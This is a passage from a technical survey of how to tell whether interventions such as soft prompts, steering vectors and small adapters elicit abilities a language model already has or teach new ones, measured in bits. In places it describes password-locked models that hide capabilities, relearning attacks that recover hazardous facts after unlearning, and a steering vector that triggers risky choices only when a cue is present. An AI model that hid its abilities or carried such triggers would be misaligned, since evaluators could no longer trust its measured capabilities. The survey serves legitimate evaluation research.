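For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, this bound is 9.9 percentage points. For a 65,536-bit steering vector it exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain similar guarantees. Such guarantees limit how much of a gain can come from memorising the fitting questions, but they don't separate elicited from taught ability, because a rule the model has just learned can also work on new questions.

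Morris and colleagues theorize that 13 parameters can be enough because the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example by writing longer solutions. Their comparison of model families gives this some indirect support, because Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. An update of a given size holds the same number of bits in either family, so the difference must come from how the models differed before the update. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and they tested only mathematics.

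### The length of the shortest program

Task complexity, the measure behind the cost reading of latent ability, converts parameters, training examples and prompts into bits of program. To make it exact, Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input occurs, and a scoring function $S$. The score of a program $P$ is its average over inputs $x$:

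$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[S(x, P(x))\big]$$

The task complexity at a target score $\delta$ is then

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The conditional task complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same minimum for programs that can also use a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count toward program length.

To measure program length in practice, Vergara-Browne and colleagues add up the bits in a Python script and in any data or weights it loads. Standard software libraries are free. They build programs in three ways:

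- **Prompts:** the program contains compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them before each question.
- **Training data:** the program contains compressed examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- **Adapters:** the program contains the trained parameters themselves, usually at 16 bits each.

The model helps compress the text, so examples it predicts well take few bits to encode. The measure counts only the finished program, not the computation used to find it, so it reflects information rather than effort.

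Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. If that program used a prompt method, the script's code accounted for 3,704 of those bits and the examples for only about 650. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, and longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

The same accounting can show that an intervention supplies less information than its size suggests. Other researchers compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For a model with three billion parameters, that is about three billion bits. The fine-tuning dataset takes only about 30 million bits, so a program that contains the data and repeats the training is about a hundred times shorter. An evaluator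 can likewise describe a soft prompt by its fitting data, random seed and training script whenever that description is shorter than the vectors.

Post-training greatly shortened the programs the models needed. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, the instruction-following test. The pretrained SmolLM3, a 3B model, kept improving on GSM8K as programs grew to about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference for either model. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. Even the longest programs barely helped the random version of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K.

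Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the effect, so they also tested translation and a reasoning task. The contamination matters less to an evaluator asking about the post-trained model as it stands, because the model had these skills before the evaluation, even though it may have learned them in post-training. It matters a lot if the claim is that pretraining produced the skills.

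Since these lengths are only upper bounds, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining training data with a few adjustable weights, but failed. They say it is unclear whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor. A short program is therefore strong evidence that the model makes a task easy, but a long one may only mean that the search was bad.

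### Can a few bits build a new skill?

A gain from a few hundred bits may not be elicited, because a few bits can either select a skill the model already has or direct general-purpose mechanisms to do something the model has never done. The date rule for "A" and "B" is an example of the second, and so is a simple cipher. Specifying how far each letter has moved along the alphabet takes fewer than five bits, and a model that can shift letters at all might then decode a shift it has rarely seen.

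Task complexity addresses part of this. If an intervention of $b$ bits reaches score $\delta$, the model must supply at least $C(T_\delta) - b$ bits of what the task requires. This bound is close to zero for the cipher, or for any other skill that takes one line of code. It is probably enormous for an organic chemistry exam, since nobody knows how to write a short program that passes one. So success with an intervention of a few hundred bits is good evidence that the model already contained most of what a complex task needs, but very weak evidence of this for a simple task.

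A model can save many bits on a task even if it had not already combined the skills the task needs. Suppose an intervention makes a model translate English into French and then reverse the order of the words. The model saves a great many bits, but almost all of them come from the translation. The reversal, and its connection to the translation, may be new. In such cases the evaluator should test which part of the task produced the gain. If the frozen model already translates well and the gain comes entirely from reversing words, the relevant task is the reversal, which is simple with or without the model.

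Training steering vectors can leave open whether an ability was elicited or taught. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors with reinforcement learning and found that they matched fully trained models on standard mathematics tests. It concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies skills already latent in the pretrained network. But the vectors are small only relative to the model. In a model with 32 layers, one vector of 4,096 numbers per layer comes to 2.1 million bits, more than a twenty-vector soft prompt. The paper also covers only a narrow range of training settings.

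*Small Vectors, Big Effects* gives better evidence because it examines what such vectors do. The last layer's vector mainly changed the first word of the reply, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most 17 bits, so that vector may have supplied far less information than its parameters could hold. An evaluator could check this by removing the vector and starting the frozen model's reply with the same word. If this reproduces the gain, the model could already produce the rest of the answer once given the first word. The penultimate layer's vector is harder to replace with text because it raised the probability of words for steps and structure throughout the reply.

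A control task of matched size would test the objection more directly. The rule that gives each of 40 topics a random letter takes 80 bits, which nominally fit into 13 parameters. If those parameters raise the real score by 15 points but can't learn the arbitrary rule with the same data and as much search, they are probably too weak to write a new rule into the network, and the real gain probably depends on something that was already easy to reach. If they do learn the arbitrary rule, a few bits are enough to teach this model something, and the evaluator needs other evidence, such as how quickly the score rises as labelled examples are added. Donoway and colleagues use this to measure the information that training actually absorbed.

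## Learning curves and sample efficiency

An intervention needs less information to select an ability than to supply one. Suppose a model has 64 ways of replying to a test question and the test requires one of them. Choosing that one takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. A label on a four-option question provides at most 2 bits, so the choice needs at least three labels. An arbitrary rule that assigns one of the four letters to each of 40 topics takes 80 bits, so it needs at least 40 labels. In practice it needs more, because topics turn up at random and a label for one gives no information about the others. An evaluator would have to draw about 171 questions on average before every topic had appeared.

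The number of examples is a crude measure, because some examples contain far more information than others. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested how many fine-tuning examples it took to unlock such models without the password. On tasks that require long responses, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it took a few hundred examples when the models answered without reasoning first. But a one-page worked solution may contain as much information as 300 four-option answers, which contain at most 600 bits in total.

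### Counting the bits that training absorbs

Donoway and colleagues therefore count bits. They start from the prequential code length, which Voita and Titov used for probes, and apply it to the fine-tuning of a whole model:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i), \qquad \ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

MDL stands for minimum description length. The model with weights $\theta_{i-1}$ has trained on the first $i-1$ examples, and $\ell$ is the number of bits it needs to encode the next label $y_i$ given the question $x_i$.

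In the sender-receiver picture, Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Bob already has the original model, the questions and the exact training recipe, including the random seeds, so Alice sends only the labels instead of the weights, which could take billions of bits. As with the probes, she encodes each label using the current model's prediction. They both then train on that label, so their models stay identical. Bob can make further passes over the labels without receiving anything more.

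Some of the bits that Alice sends are of no lasting use, because even the final model can't predict new labels perfectly. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts what the final model, with weights $\theta^*$, would need for $n$ fresh labels:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

$L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits per label on questions outside the training set. EDL is the area between the loss curve for the first pass and the final test loss.

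Take 100 four-option labels that cost 2 bits each at the start, which is what guessing costs, and 0.5 bits each for the final model. The loss can fall at different times:

| When the loss falls | Code length | Final model's cost for 100 new labels | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first five examples | 57.5 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Steadily over all 100 examples | 125 | 50 | 75 |
| Only in later passes over the same data | 200 | 50 | 150 |

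The final test loss is the same in every row, as is the final score if the predictions match. The first curve suggests that the labels only had to select something already in the model, while the second suggests that the model kept learning from each label. The third could mean that the task was hard to learn or that the optimiser was slow to start.

An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss that any model of the same kind could reach. Researchers rarely know that loss, but they can compute EDL with only a training log and a test set. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) arrives at almost the same quantity by measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It estimates this from the area under the loss curve above the final loss. The paper describes this estimate as a simple heuristic and favors a more rigorous one, which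 adds up how far a student model's predictions differ from a teacher's.

### What simple models of learning predict

Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to show what EDL does and doesn't measure. In the first, the labels are random, so training cannot bring the loss on new four-option questions below 2 bits. A model that starts at 2 bits therefore has an expected EDL of zero. If it memorises the training labels, EDL can become negative, because overconfidence raises its loss on new questions above 2 bits.

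This prediction depends on the model being well calibrated initially. Suppose a frozen model puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its average loss on a random label is then 5 bits. If it learns within five examples to spread its probability evenly, it has absorbed 15 bits from labels that contain nothing to learn. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found a similar effect when it trained models on random sequences and the loss on unseen random sequences fell as well. An evaluator can avoid this by using separate questions to calibrate the model's confidence before measuring the curve.

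The second toy model is about choosing between rules. On average, a label can't provide more information about which rule applies than the label's own entropy, which is at most 2 bits for four options. Donoway and colleagues argue that one label can provide $\log_2 m$ bits about which of $m$ rules applies, however little information the label itself contains. This is right for a surprising label but wrong as an average. Suppose a learner considers 64 rules equally likely, and on some question one rule predicts C and the other 63 predict B. If the answer is C, the label provides 6 bits and identifies the rule. But the learner expects B 63 times out of 64, and B excludes only one rule, so the average is about 0.12 bits.

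The toy model still explains why elicitation can need so few labels, because choosing the right rule helps on every question. If four rules give four different answers to every question, a single label identifies the right rule. The model learns 2 bits from that label and saves 2 bits on every later question.

In a third toy model, a rule applies to only a share $\pi$ of questions. If it saves $\Delta$ bits on each of them, it lowers the average loss by $\pi\Delta$. A dangerous ability that saves 2 bits on 2% of a test's questions therefore lowers the average loss by only 0.04 bits, which an evaluator would easily miss. It is better to measure a narrow ability on questions that all require it.

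The coverage model describes teaching. A task consists of $K$ separate concepts, each of which saves $\Delta$ bits per question once the model has seen an example of it. After $n$ examples drawn at random, the expected EDL is approximately

$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

The arbitrary rule for 40 topics fits this description, with $K = 40$ and $\Delta = 2$. The table compares it with an ability that five examples unlock completely, taking the loss from 2 bits to zero:

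| Examples | Topics seen | EDL, arbitrary rule | Per example | EDL, unlocked ability | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 2.1 | 0.21 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 39% | 7.2 | 0.36 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 63% | 21.1 | 0.53 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 72 | 83% | 43.0 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 160 | 98% | 72.7 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 100% | 80.0 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.03 |

For the arbitrary rule, EDL per example rises at first. With ten examples, the model still fails on most topics in the test, so most of the bits Alice sent count as leftover loss. As the examples cover more topics, more of the labels she sent help the model answer new questions. EDL per example peaks at about $1.79K$ examples (72 here), after which most new examples repeat topics the model already knows. For the unlocked ability, EDL per example falls throughout the table.

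With 20 examples or fewer, the arbitrary rule has the smaller total EDL because the model has hardly learned it yet. A low EDL from one small dataset is therefore not evidence of elicitation. The evaluator needs the whole learning curve and the test loss at each point.

### Scoring only the answer

Donoway and colleagues' fifth toy model separates the format of a reply from its content. If the labels read "The answer is C", the model has to learn the first three words as well as the letter. Suppose the frozen model's loss on those words is 8 bits, and training brings it steadily down to zero over ten examples. Format then adds about 40 bits to EDL, more than five times the 7.5 bits in the first row of the worked example. These bits come early in training, so EDL per example can fall for a while, which looks like elicitation even if the model is learning the task from scratch.

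They recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand through instructions or worked examples. On a four-option test, the evaluator can also rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D so that they add up to one. A model that guesses evenly then starts at exactly 2 bits, however much probability it gave to other words.

### Elicitation and teaching in trained models

The empirical companion to this theory, *Bits That Count*, measures EDL in arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. According to the preview that Donoway and colleagues give of its results, the models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The results followed the toy models in several ways:

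- When the ability was already there, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew.
- When training had to teach the ability, EDL per token rose first.
- When the researchers randomly permuted the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.
- Methods that train few parameters fell behind full fine-tuning once EDL passed roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and more than 1 bit for teaching.

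If the last result applied to a steering vector of 4,096 numbers, the limit would be 41 to 410 bits for elicitation and more than 4,096 bits for teaching. But the result comes from fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues say the thresholds still lack a theoretical explanation.

In the most important experiment, the model gained related knowledge before its learning curve on the target task was measured. For example, it first learned to multiply in problems written with an operator. Training on the target task then behaved like elicitation instead of teaching, and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is much better evidence than a comparison of easy and hard tasks, because only the model's preparation changes.

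The experiment does not show what the preparation supplied. Practice at multiplication also makes a model more familiar with long numbers and short numerical answers, and either could speed up later learning. A good comparison would give another copy of the model equal practice at a different operation with the same notation. The experiment also compares a model that lacks a skill with one that has just learned it. A model that has partly learned the skill probably falls in between, and the theory does not specify how many bits separate teaching from elicitation.

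The observed shape of the curve also depends on the size of the smallest dataset. If it takes five examples to unlock an ability, EDL per example will be close to zero at three examples, rise at five and fall after that. If a model learns a new skill in just 50 examples and the smallest dataset has 100, the evaluator will see only the fall. The smallest datasets should therefore contain just a few examples.

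### Ways that speed can mislead

EDL depends on the optimiser. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of gradient descent, one with a tenth of the other's learning rate. The slower run makes worse predictions for longer, so its code is longer, even if both reach the same test loss. All three rows of the worked example could come from one model and one dataset at different learning rates, and a learning rate of zero would give an EDL of zero.

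They regard this dependence as a feature because some methods do extract information from data more efficiently. That is reasonable when the aim is to compare training methods. An evaluator making a claim about a model should instead search for the recipe that gives the shortest code at a given test loss, and put the same effort into this search for each control. A small EDL with a large gain is fairly good evidence that the task was easy for that model to learn, but a large EDL may only reflect a poor recipe.

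Models can also learn shortcuts very quickly. On the genre facts of Zhong and colleagues, a few labels are enough to teach a model to always answer "jazz", and the gain looks just like one from eliciting a latent ability. EDL can't distinguish the two, and Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how a model's predictions improved. Shuffling the labels among the examples keeps "jazz" just as common, so a second learning curve on shuffled labels shows how many bits the shortcut accounts for.

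A more difficult objection is that a good learner can pick up something new from a few examples, such as the date rule for "A" and "B". Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* that the better a model already compresses a dataset, the faster it adapts to that dataset. So familiarity with a kind of text may speed up learning on any task that uses it.

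Assigning arbitrary letters to topics is a weak control for whether fast learning shows prior ability. It would help to add a meaningful but newly invented rule, such as choosing the option that names the heaviest object. The model probably learned about weight in pretraining, but it is very unlikely to have practised applying this rule. If it also learns invented rules from five examples, then learning the real task from five examples is weak evidence that it already had the ability. Needing so few examples would still show that the ability is easy to obtain, which is enough if "the model already could" is a claim about effort, and often enough if it is a claim about risk.

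An intervention can also add a new ability without the model learning it from labels. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an algorithm for exact addition directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The agent's practice problems had at most 12 digits, and it could not run the models on anything longer. In all ten official sessions, the modified models scored 100% at every length up to 30 digits, on 100 problems per length. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model, reasoning step by step, solved 15% of a small sample at 15 digits and none at 20, mostly because it reached its length limit before answering. Accuracy after light fine-tuning on the same practice material also fell as the numbers grew.

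The agent clearly taught the models something, but most of what it supplied was an algorithm that the agent already knew. A code length for the labels would not include that algorithm. This method changes the weights, but label code length also leaves out information supplied to a frozen model whenever an evaluator writes contrasting prompts by hand or another model decides when to steer, so the evaluator has to count that information separately.

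The opposite error is to conclude from a slow curve that the model lacked the ability. The few hundred MMLU examples show that even an ability researchers know is present can take a while to recover. Scoring only the answer letter can slow the curve further on problems that require several steps. A model that can solve a problem in ten written steps may be unable to name the answer immediately, and its loss will then fall slowly or not at all. The evaluator can instead let the model write out its reasoning first, then score the letter that follows.

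The training method may also be responsible. Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues found that very small updates worked less well with supervised training than with reinforcement learning, and less well on smaller models than on larger ones.

### Curves for soft prompts and steering vectors

Donoway and colleagues define EDL for changes to a model's weights. The definition extends easily to interventions on a frozen model, though no published study appears to have tested this. Alice and Bob share the frozen model and update a soft prompt $\phi$ instead of the weights.

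Copying the method exactly would work badly, because soft prompts usually need many passes over their data. The first pass might barely change the prompt, which would produce the 150 bits in the last row of the worked example even if the model already had the ability. A better approach is to fit a fresh prompt to each of several growing sets of labels, training it until its loss on separate development questions stops falling. The evaluator then uses each prompt to encode the next block of labels, as Voita and Titov did with probes.

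Luck is another problem. If the cost of a label typically varies by about 1 bit, the total for 100 labels has a standard deviation of about 10 bits, which is more than the 7.5 bits that the evaluator might be trying to measure. In expectation, though, a prompt's cost for the next label equals its average cost on any fresh question from the same source. The evaluator can therefore replace the cost of each block with the loss on one large test set:

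$$\text{EDL} \approx \sum_{j} n_j\,\big[L_{\text{test}}(\phi_{j-1}) - L_{\text{test}}(\phi^*)\big]$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of labels in block $j$, $\phi_{j-1}$ is the prompt fitted to all the earlier blocks, $\phi^*$ is the prompt fitted to all the labels, and $\phi_0$ means no prompt. Using the same test questions every time cancels much of the noise.

In this invented example, the evaluator fits soft prompts to the real answers and to an arbitrary rule, and both end at the same test loss:

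| Labels used for fitting | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss, real answers | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test loss, arbitrary rule | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

For the real answers, EDL is 5 × 1.5 + 15 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.1 = 15 bits. For the arbitrary rule, it is about 75 bits. The soft prompt can evidently teach this model something new, but this took about five times as much information as the real answers did. Repeating both curves with different labels and random seeds would show whether the gap is reliable. A curve on an early checkpoint would show whether later training made the real task easier to learn.

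The same procedure works for a steering vector that the evaluator fits by gradient descent. The learning curve is harder to interpret when the vector is the average difference between contrasting pairs. If the differences are similar, their average changes little after the first few pairs, whatever the vector does to the model, so the curve may flatten early for purely statistical reasons. The evaluator should also choose the vector's strength on the same development questions for every number of pairs.

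Some latent perturbations have no such curve. Yu and colleagues use no correct answers, so Alice would have no labels to send. Plotting the score against the number of updates would instead measure how much computation the method needs. For these methods, random directions with an equal number of attempts remain the more useful control.

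## Held-out tasks as evidence of existing representations

A learning curve measures how much information the fitting labels had to supply. An evaluator can also test an intervention on questions whose answers the labels could not have supplied. If a soft prompt fitted to questions about medieval battles also helps a model name the parasites that cause tropical diseases, the names must have come from the model, because the fitting data doesn't contain them.

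Let $D$ be the fitting data, $\theta$ the model's weights, $X$ the held-out questions and $Y$ their answers. The information that the weights and the fitting data together hold about the answers has two parts:

$$I(Y;\theta,D \mid X) = I(Y;D \mid X) + I(Y;\theta \mid D,X)$$

The total information available about the correct answers to the held-out questions is what the fitting data provides alone plus what the weights add. The model's output can't contain more information about those answers than this total, because it depends only on the weights, the fitting data, the question and some random numbers. If the fitting data alone provides no information about the correct answers, any knowledge in the model's held-out answers depends on the weights.

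The argument therefore requires the fitting and held-out sets to be independent, and it is easy to assume wrongly that they are. Facts about different people in LAMA seemed independent, but a classifier trained only on the fitting data predicted many of the held-out facts.

### Testing independence

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) needed collections of facts in which knowing all but one would not help anyone guess the last. For one collection, they started from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They removed questions that test a skill, such as working out what a program returns, and questions that closely resembled others. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of the removed questions could probably have been kept, but a smaller dataset is better than one in which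 some facts help a model guess others, which could invalidate the result.

They also tested independence directly by training a model on invented birth years for randomly generated names, so the model had not learned any of them beforehand. After training on four-fifths of the names, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, where guessing would give 25%. The 31.2% was the highest accuracy on the test names across six learning rates and six passes through the data, and selecting the best result this way could explain much of the excess over guessing.

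Evaluators can test an intervention on facts a model hasn't learned by using events from after its training data ends. Well-known facts don't work for this test, because every capable model has learned them. If fitting the intervention to some of the later events helps the model with others, the fitted and held-out events share information.

Small flaws in the data can substantially change the results. In an early version of the birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different years. Using that version, Deeb and Roger recovered facts that a model had supposedly unlearned. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three unlearning methods. It isn't obvious why the duplicates had this effect, since a namesake's birthday does not reveal anyone else's.

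### A ladder of splits

Held-out questions can be independent of the fitting data in some respects but not in others. Suppose an evaluator fits a soft prompt to English four-option questions on 30 topics, including chemistry. Each row of the table moves the test further from the fitting data:

| Held-out set | Example | What success rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Other chemistry questions | Memorised answers to the fitting questions | Patterns within a topic, common answers, a taught rule |
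| New topics | Geology questions | Patterns tied to the fitted topics | A preferred letter, a habit of choosing the longest option, a taught rule |
| New formats or languages | Open-ended questions in French | Letter preferences and other habits of the format | A general change such as longer reasoning, a taught rule |
| New tasks that share only the supposed skill | Finding the flaw in a planned experiment | Anything specific to exam questions | A taught procedure broad enough for both tasks |

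It helps if each held-out task differs from the training task in only one way. If a soft prompt fails on a task that changes the topic, format and language at once, such as open-ended geology questions in French, the evaluator can't tell which change caused the failure.

The evaluator should run a shuffled-answer control through the same tests. A soft prompt that only makes the model write longer answers may improve scores on every test, and the control would show a similar gain. The evaluator should choose the learning rate and steering strength using questions similar to those used for fitting, not the held-out questions.

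### Recovering facts after unlearning

Deeb and Roger used independent facts to study unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A model that fails questions after unlearning may have lost the facts, or it may still store them and no longer produce them. They separated these possibilities as follows:

1. Split the facts at random into five sets of 157. Four of the sets form $T$ and the fifth forms $V$.
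2. Make the model unlearn both $T$ and $V$, using the facts written as plain text.
3. Fine-tune the model on the facts in $T$, now written as multiple-choice questions.
4. Test it on $V$.

The facts in $T$ can't teach the facts in $V$. But if unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, training on $T$ could reverse that tendency for both sets. They measured the result as

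$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods when unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Most of these facts were evidently still in the weights.

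The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one recovered to 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the model would have regained only 80% of its accuracy above guessing. A model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 42% by guessing. This doesn't change the conclusion, but an evaluator using the measure should first subtract the guessing rate from both scores.

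The test can also come out negative. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35% on the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never seen them would score about the same.

Deeb and Roger also built a model that they could be sure had hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to suppress some of those birthdays while keeping others, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

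The same design works without changing the weights, by fitting a soft prompt or a steering vector to $T$, but a failure would then be less informative.

Researchers now use the design to judge new unlearning methods, among them *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) and Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The latter compared a common method, RMU, with a combination of three newer techniques on Llama 3.1 8B:

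| Facts | Original model | RMU, before → after retraining | Combined method, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Years of historical events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

RMU mostly hides the facts. The combined method either removes them or hides them better, and the accuracy after retraining can't show which. Xiao and colleagues' theory suggests that it hides them better. They find that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the directions in which activations vary most, and that retraining reverses these changes quickly. Their method changes directions with less variation. According to their approximation, a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. They also argue that retraining can't reliably reconstruct these low-variance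 directions even with unlimited steps. The facts could therefore remain in the weights where this kind of retraining doesn't reach them.

### Steering vectors on new questions

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested steering vectors on new datasets and new kinds of prompt, changing only one of the two at a time. Each question came with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. The vectors were meant to make the model mention the cue in its reasoning.

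On Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the professor by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA. Vectors worked about as well on other cues and datasets as on the ones they were built from. The size of the effect depended mainly on the test questions.

A fixed vector built from remarks about a professor can't contain the text of a metadata block in another prompt. If adding the vector makes the model mention that block, the information must come from the model's own processing of the prompt. This conclusion is safe, but it is unsurprising because the unsteered model already mentioned the cue in 47% of its responses on GPQA.

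Steering had almost no effect on Qwen-3.5 9B on BBH and MMLU, but vectors built on those datasets increased mentions on GPQA. When the dataset used to build a vector matters this little, it is especially important to check that random vectors of the same length don't have the same effect.

Average results can hide a lot of variation. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that vectors that worked well in their original setting usually still worked when the prompts changed, though less strongly on average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering pushed between 3% and 50% of samples the wrong way, depending on the dataset. An evaluator should therefore report how many held-out questions an intervention fixed and how many it broke, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

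*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer to the last row of the ladder. It fitted vectors on mathematics for models that it had also trained, then tested them on logic questions (LogiQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), with eight attempts at each:

| Model | Gain on LogiQA, in points | Gain on LiveCodeBench, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 2.6 |
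| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The programming gains are smaller than the LogiQA gains, but they are better evidence. LogiQA questions have four options, so just making the eight answers more varied could raise the score, whereas a program rarely works by luck. The vector might still have taught a general habit, such as checking each step, that helps with both mathematics and programming.

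A vector's success in another model is weak evidence of elicitation, because any information stored in the vector moves with it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* exchanged trained reasoning vectors between related models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and the receiving model usually improved. Later training had evidently preserved the vectors' effects.

### Soft prompts on new tasks and models

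Soft prompts transfer less evenly. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) fitted them to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, find objects in pictures, then gave the same vectors to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for this task, rose by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and fell by an average of 3.1 on the other seven, for an average gain of 0.8 points across all 20.

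On the new model, the vectors also did better than a written description of what they expressed on 18 of the 20 datasets, so they carried something the description missed. This may have been a more effective way to ask for what the model already knew, as the paper's title suggests, or it may have been details of how each dataset defines its objects, which the vectors would have taught the model. To tell which, the evaluator would need to test the vectors on a new dataset that defines the same objects differently.

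*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes a strong correlation, based on a method called SPoT, between the similarity of two tasks and how well a soft prompt transfers from one to the other. Elicitation and teaching would both produce this correlation, because similar tasks draw on the same existing abilities and also share patterns that a soft prompt can learn. SPoT also tunes the transferred prompt on the new task, so its gains don't come from a held-out test.

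### A taught name for existing knowledge

The second term in the equation, $I(Y;\theta \mid D,X)$, also includes information that requires the weights and the fitting data together. For example, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave a real city a codename such as "City 12345". Their training data gave only the city's distance and direction from other cities. They kept Gemma 3 12B's weights fixed and trained a steering vector that they added wherever the codename appeared. The model could then often name the city and answer other questions about it.

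The fitting data contained nothing about topics such as the city's food, so correct answers to the new questions show that the model already had knowledge of the city. They don't show that it already understood the codename, because training had to supply the link between the name and its meaning, as with the invented word "~kidmode". That link requires little information, since choosing one city out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits.

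Wang and colleagues suggest that training finds a representation the model already has, and that many parts of the network use it. This probably explains why the effect spreads so widely. However, their trained vectors pointed in quite different directions from the obvious one, the difference between the activations for the city's real name and for its codename. Retraining from another random start also gave a different direction. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from different prompt types steered about equally well, although their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction. Good transfer is evidence that the model represents something relevant, but it doesn't identify the representation.

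Another of their experiments shows why testing on similar examples isn't enough. They trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. With the vector, the model was almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the same kind, but it did worse than the original model when tested on whether it could report having such a trigger.

### Taught rules also transfer

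Independence is a reasonable assumption for facts, but it usually fails for skills. Someone can learn how to add from a few worked additions, but not when a king was crowned. When the assumption fails, $I(Y;D \mid X)$ in the equation is large, because anyone who works out the rule from the fitting data can answer every new question.

Zhong and Andreas's random transformer passed a test on held-out modular additions. An evaluator who relied only on that test would conclude that a network with random weights could already do modular addition.

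Higher rows of the ladder don't fully solve this. If a soft prompt teaches a model to carry digits, the gain could extend to longer numbers, to French and to word problems about shopping, and so pass every test. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same limit for unlearning. They say their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that can't be inferred from one another.

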